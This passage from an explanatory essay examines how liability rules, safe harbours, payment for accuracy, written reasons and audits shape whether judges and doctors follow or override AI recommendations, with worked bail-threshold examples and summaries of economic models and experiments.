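A *safe harbour* is a rule that shields people from liability if they meet certain conditions. A law that cut the judge's cost of a miss by 5 only when the machine recommended release would work like the protection from blame that may explain Albright's results in Kentucky. It would create a deviation cost of 5, because a miss would cost her 4 if the machine had recommended release and 9 if it had not. Her thresholds would be the same as with the one-way charge.

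Complete protection would go too far. If she faced no penalty for a miss whenever the machine had recommended release, she would release everyone in that group, whatever she learned in court. That would lower the loss slightly at a sensitivity of 1, from 330 to 315, but raise it at a sensitivity of 2, from 199 to 258.

In medicine, legal protection has traditionally depended on the *standard of care*, the treatment that the profession accepts. In a *JAMA* analysis summarized by the trade publication HealthExec, W. Nicholson Price and colleagues see a higher risk of lawsuits for doctors who reject AI advice that matches established care or follow AI advice that departs from it. The law professor Sara Gerke told Medical Economics, for *Inside AI malpractice law*, that this protection may discourage doctors from relying on correct but nonstandard AI recommendations.

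One proposed alternative is to make the AI's advice the standard for judging a doctor's liability. Dai and Singh (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, compare this proposal with current practice in a theoretical model. The two differ when the AI recommends a nonstandard treatment, such as an unusually high dose of a cancer drug. Under current practice, a doctor who follows that advice can be liable if it harms the patient, though the AI's support reduces her liability, and a doctor who gives the standard dose is safe. Under the proposal, a doctor who follows the advice is safe, and one who gives the standard dose can be liable. Departing from a standard recommendation is also risky, so under the proposal doctors face a deviation cost whichever treatment the AI recommends.

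Dai and Singh find that neither scheme is better for all patients, partly because a doctor, unlike a bail judge, may be able to choose whether to consult the AI. She may use it when she is nearly certain what to do, since she gets paid for using it and it will probably agree with her. She may then avoid it in less certain cases where it could help, because overruling it would expose her to legal liability. Tinglong Dai describes the same result in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023), saying that doctors overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them.

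A more accurate AI can make a doctor less willing to consult it, because she faces a larger expected liability if she ignores its advice. The model also includes an insurer that pays for the AI only if the doctor follows its advice, which in effect charges her for overrides. This leads to less needless use of the AI than paying every time.

Recent proposals attach protection to different conditions. *Who pays when AI steers your doctor wrong?* reports that Representative Greg Murphy, in a letter to Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, suggested a safe harbour for doctors and the AI products they use. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would protect participants in a supervised trial programme who are in "substantial compliance". That protection depends on following the programme's rules, so it need not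 create a deviation cost unless the rules require agreement with the AI.

A third possibility is to move liability from the doctor to the hospital. A *JAMA* Viewpoint, *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), points out that doctors who are sued could cite guidelines from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI to argue that the organisation is responsible. If that argument worked equally well whatever the AI had advised, it would act as an ordinary indemnity, lowering the doctor's cost of a miss after either recommendation and probably reducing her incentive to take care.

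### How liability affects care

The economists Marie Obidzinski and Yves Oytana study how liability affects the care people take. Their 2025 paper, *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, models a company that sells an AI that predicts whether a risky action, such as an aggressive treatment, will do harm. The user can work to find out whether the treatment would bring any benefit if it did no harm. She treats the patient if the prediction is favourable and she hasn't learned that the treatment is useless.

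Let $\alpha$ be the share of the loss that the user bears, $\tilde q$ the probability she gives to the AI being right, $v$ the chance that a harmless treatment is beneficial, and $c$ the harm. She increases her effort $e$, the probability of finding out, until its marginal cost equals

$$\alpha\,(1-\tilde q)(1-v)\,c.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm is 4, half of harmless treatments bring no benefit, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and effort costs $e^2/2$. A user who bears the whole loss and knows the AI's accuracy chooses an effort of 0.4, which is also best for society. If she thinks the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, she chooses 0.2. She would also choose 0.2 if she knew the AI's accuracy but bore only half the loss.

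If the user has correct beliefs, making her fully liable is optimal. Full liability also leads the company to choose the right accuracy, because she will pay more for an AI that saves her from liability. If she overrates the AI, the company can exploit her mistake. It makes the AI too accurate for its cost if she overestimates the value of an improvement, and not accurate enough if she underestimates it. Giving the company part of the liability can then help, although it also directly reduces the user's reason to take care.

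The danger of shifting liability is clearer in an earlier version of the theory, *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022), where a user never makes the effort if the company bears all the liability. In their model, the best rule is generally negligence, which holds the company liable only if its AI falls below a required quality. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh) similarly concludes that holding operators of AI systems liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the systems.

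These results give some support to the indemnity in the bail example. A fully liable user bears society's whole loss and no more, whereas the judge's cost of a miss is 9, more than twice the public's cost of 4. Reducing her cost to 4 would give her the incentives of a fully liable user, but reducing it further would make her careless as well as too lenient.

Obidzinski and Oytana's 2025 model can't show how liability affects overrides, because it fixes the rule for when the user acts. They do this to keep the analysis tractable, and acknowledge that the rule isn't always optimal. Fear of a lawsuit therefore can't make a user in the model more cautious, and that response matters most for an overcautious judge or doctor.

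### Paying for accuracy

A bonus for every correct decision adds the same amount to the cost of both errors. For the judge, a bonus of $r$ gives a threshold of $(1+r)/(10+2r)$. A bonus of about 1.67 would raise the threshold to 0.20, but a larger one would overshoot and move it towards 0.50.

The court could avoid overshooting by penalizing her in proportion to its own costs, $r$ for a false alarm and $4r$ for a miss. Her threshold would then be $(1+r)/(10+5r)$, which approaches 0.20 as $r$ grows but never passes it. A colleague who shared the court's costs would stay at 0.20, so the court wouldn't need to know anyone's bias. However, it would need to observe both kinds of error, and the penalties would have to be very large. Raising her threshold to 0.19 would take a penalty of 18 for a false alarm and 72 for a miss.

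The laboratory evidence on paying for accuracy is mixed. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) asked almost 1,500 people to estimate prices. Some received fixed pay, some were paid for performance, and some competed in a tournament. People with financial incentives relied more on the algorithm than those with fixed pay. Experiments by Arkes and others in 1986 and by Ashton in 1990 found the opposite, apparently because people paid for results put effort into their own judgement instead of using the algorithm.

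Putting money at stake reduced people's reliance on AI advice in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which tested what people do when the advice is wrong. Participants with money at stake asked for advice less often, and when they had it, they were more likely to overrule it and were more often right. Without advice, the money made no meaningful difference to their accuracy.

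These two results could both be true if payment makes people think harder about whether to follow the advice. The *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) experiment doesn't fit that explanation well. It offered human raters a bonus for accuracy, with and without AI assistance such as search results and evidence. The bonus didn't significantly raise overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance on the AI, though it seemed to help unassisted raters with the harder examples.

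None of this evidence shows whether payment can correct a bias towards one kind of error. The experiments measured how much people relied on AI and how accurate they were, so the results can't show whether a cautious judge would, if paid, start to release people at 15 per cent risk.

### Written reasons and audits

Requiring a written reason for an override is a mild charge for overriding. Suppose the judge must write a reason whenever she detains someone against a recommendation to release, and writing it costs her 0.5. Her threshold after that recommendation rises to 0.15, and the principal's loss falls from 330 to 308.

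Writing reasons uses up the judge's time, however, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. McLaughlin and Spiess note that the best policy changes if the designer also counts the decision maker's extra costs. The judge would write about 51 reasons per 1,000 defendants, at a total cost of about 26. If the court valued her time as she does, it would lose slightly more than it gained. Requiring reasons would then be worthwhile only if it did something else, such as making her notice when she has no good reason or giving the defendant something to appeal against.

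There is little field evidence on the effect of requiring people to give reasons. Kentucky required a reason and Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval, but neither case isolates the effect of the requirement, because each requirement came with a recommendation or flag that could itself have changed people's decisions.

The effect of an audit should depend on what triggers it. If the court audits only overrides that ended badly, judges have more to lose from a mistaken release against the machine's recommendation, and an overcautious judge has even less reason to release anyone the machine would detain. Mistaken detentions would never trigger such an audit. Auditing a random sample of detentions ordered against a recommendation to release would discourage unnecessary detentions, though the auditors would have to assess the judge's reasons from the file alone.
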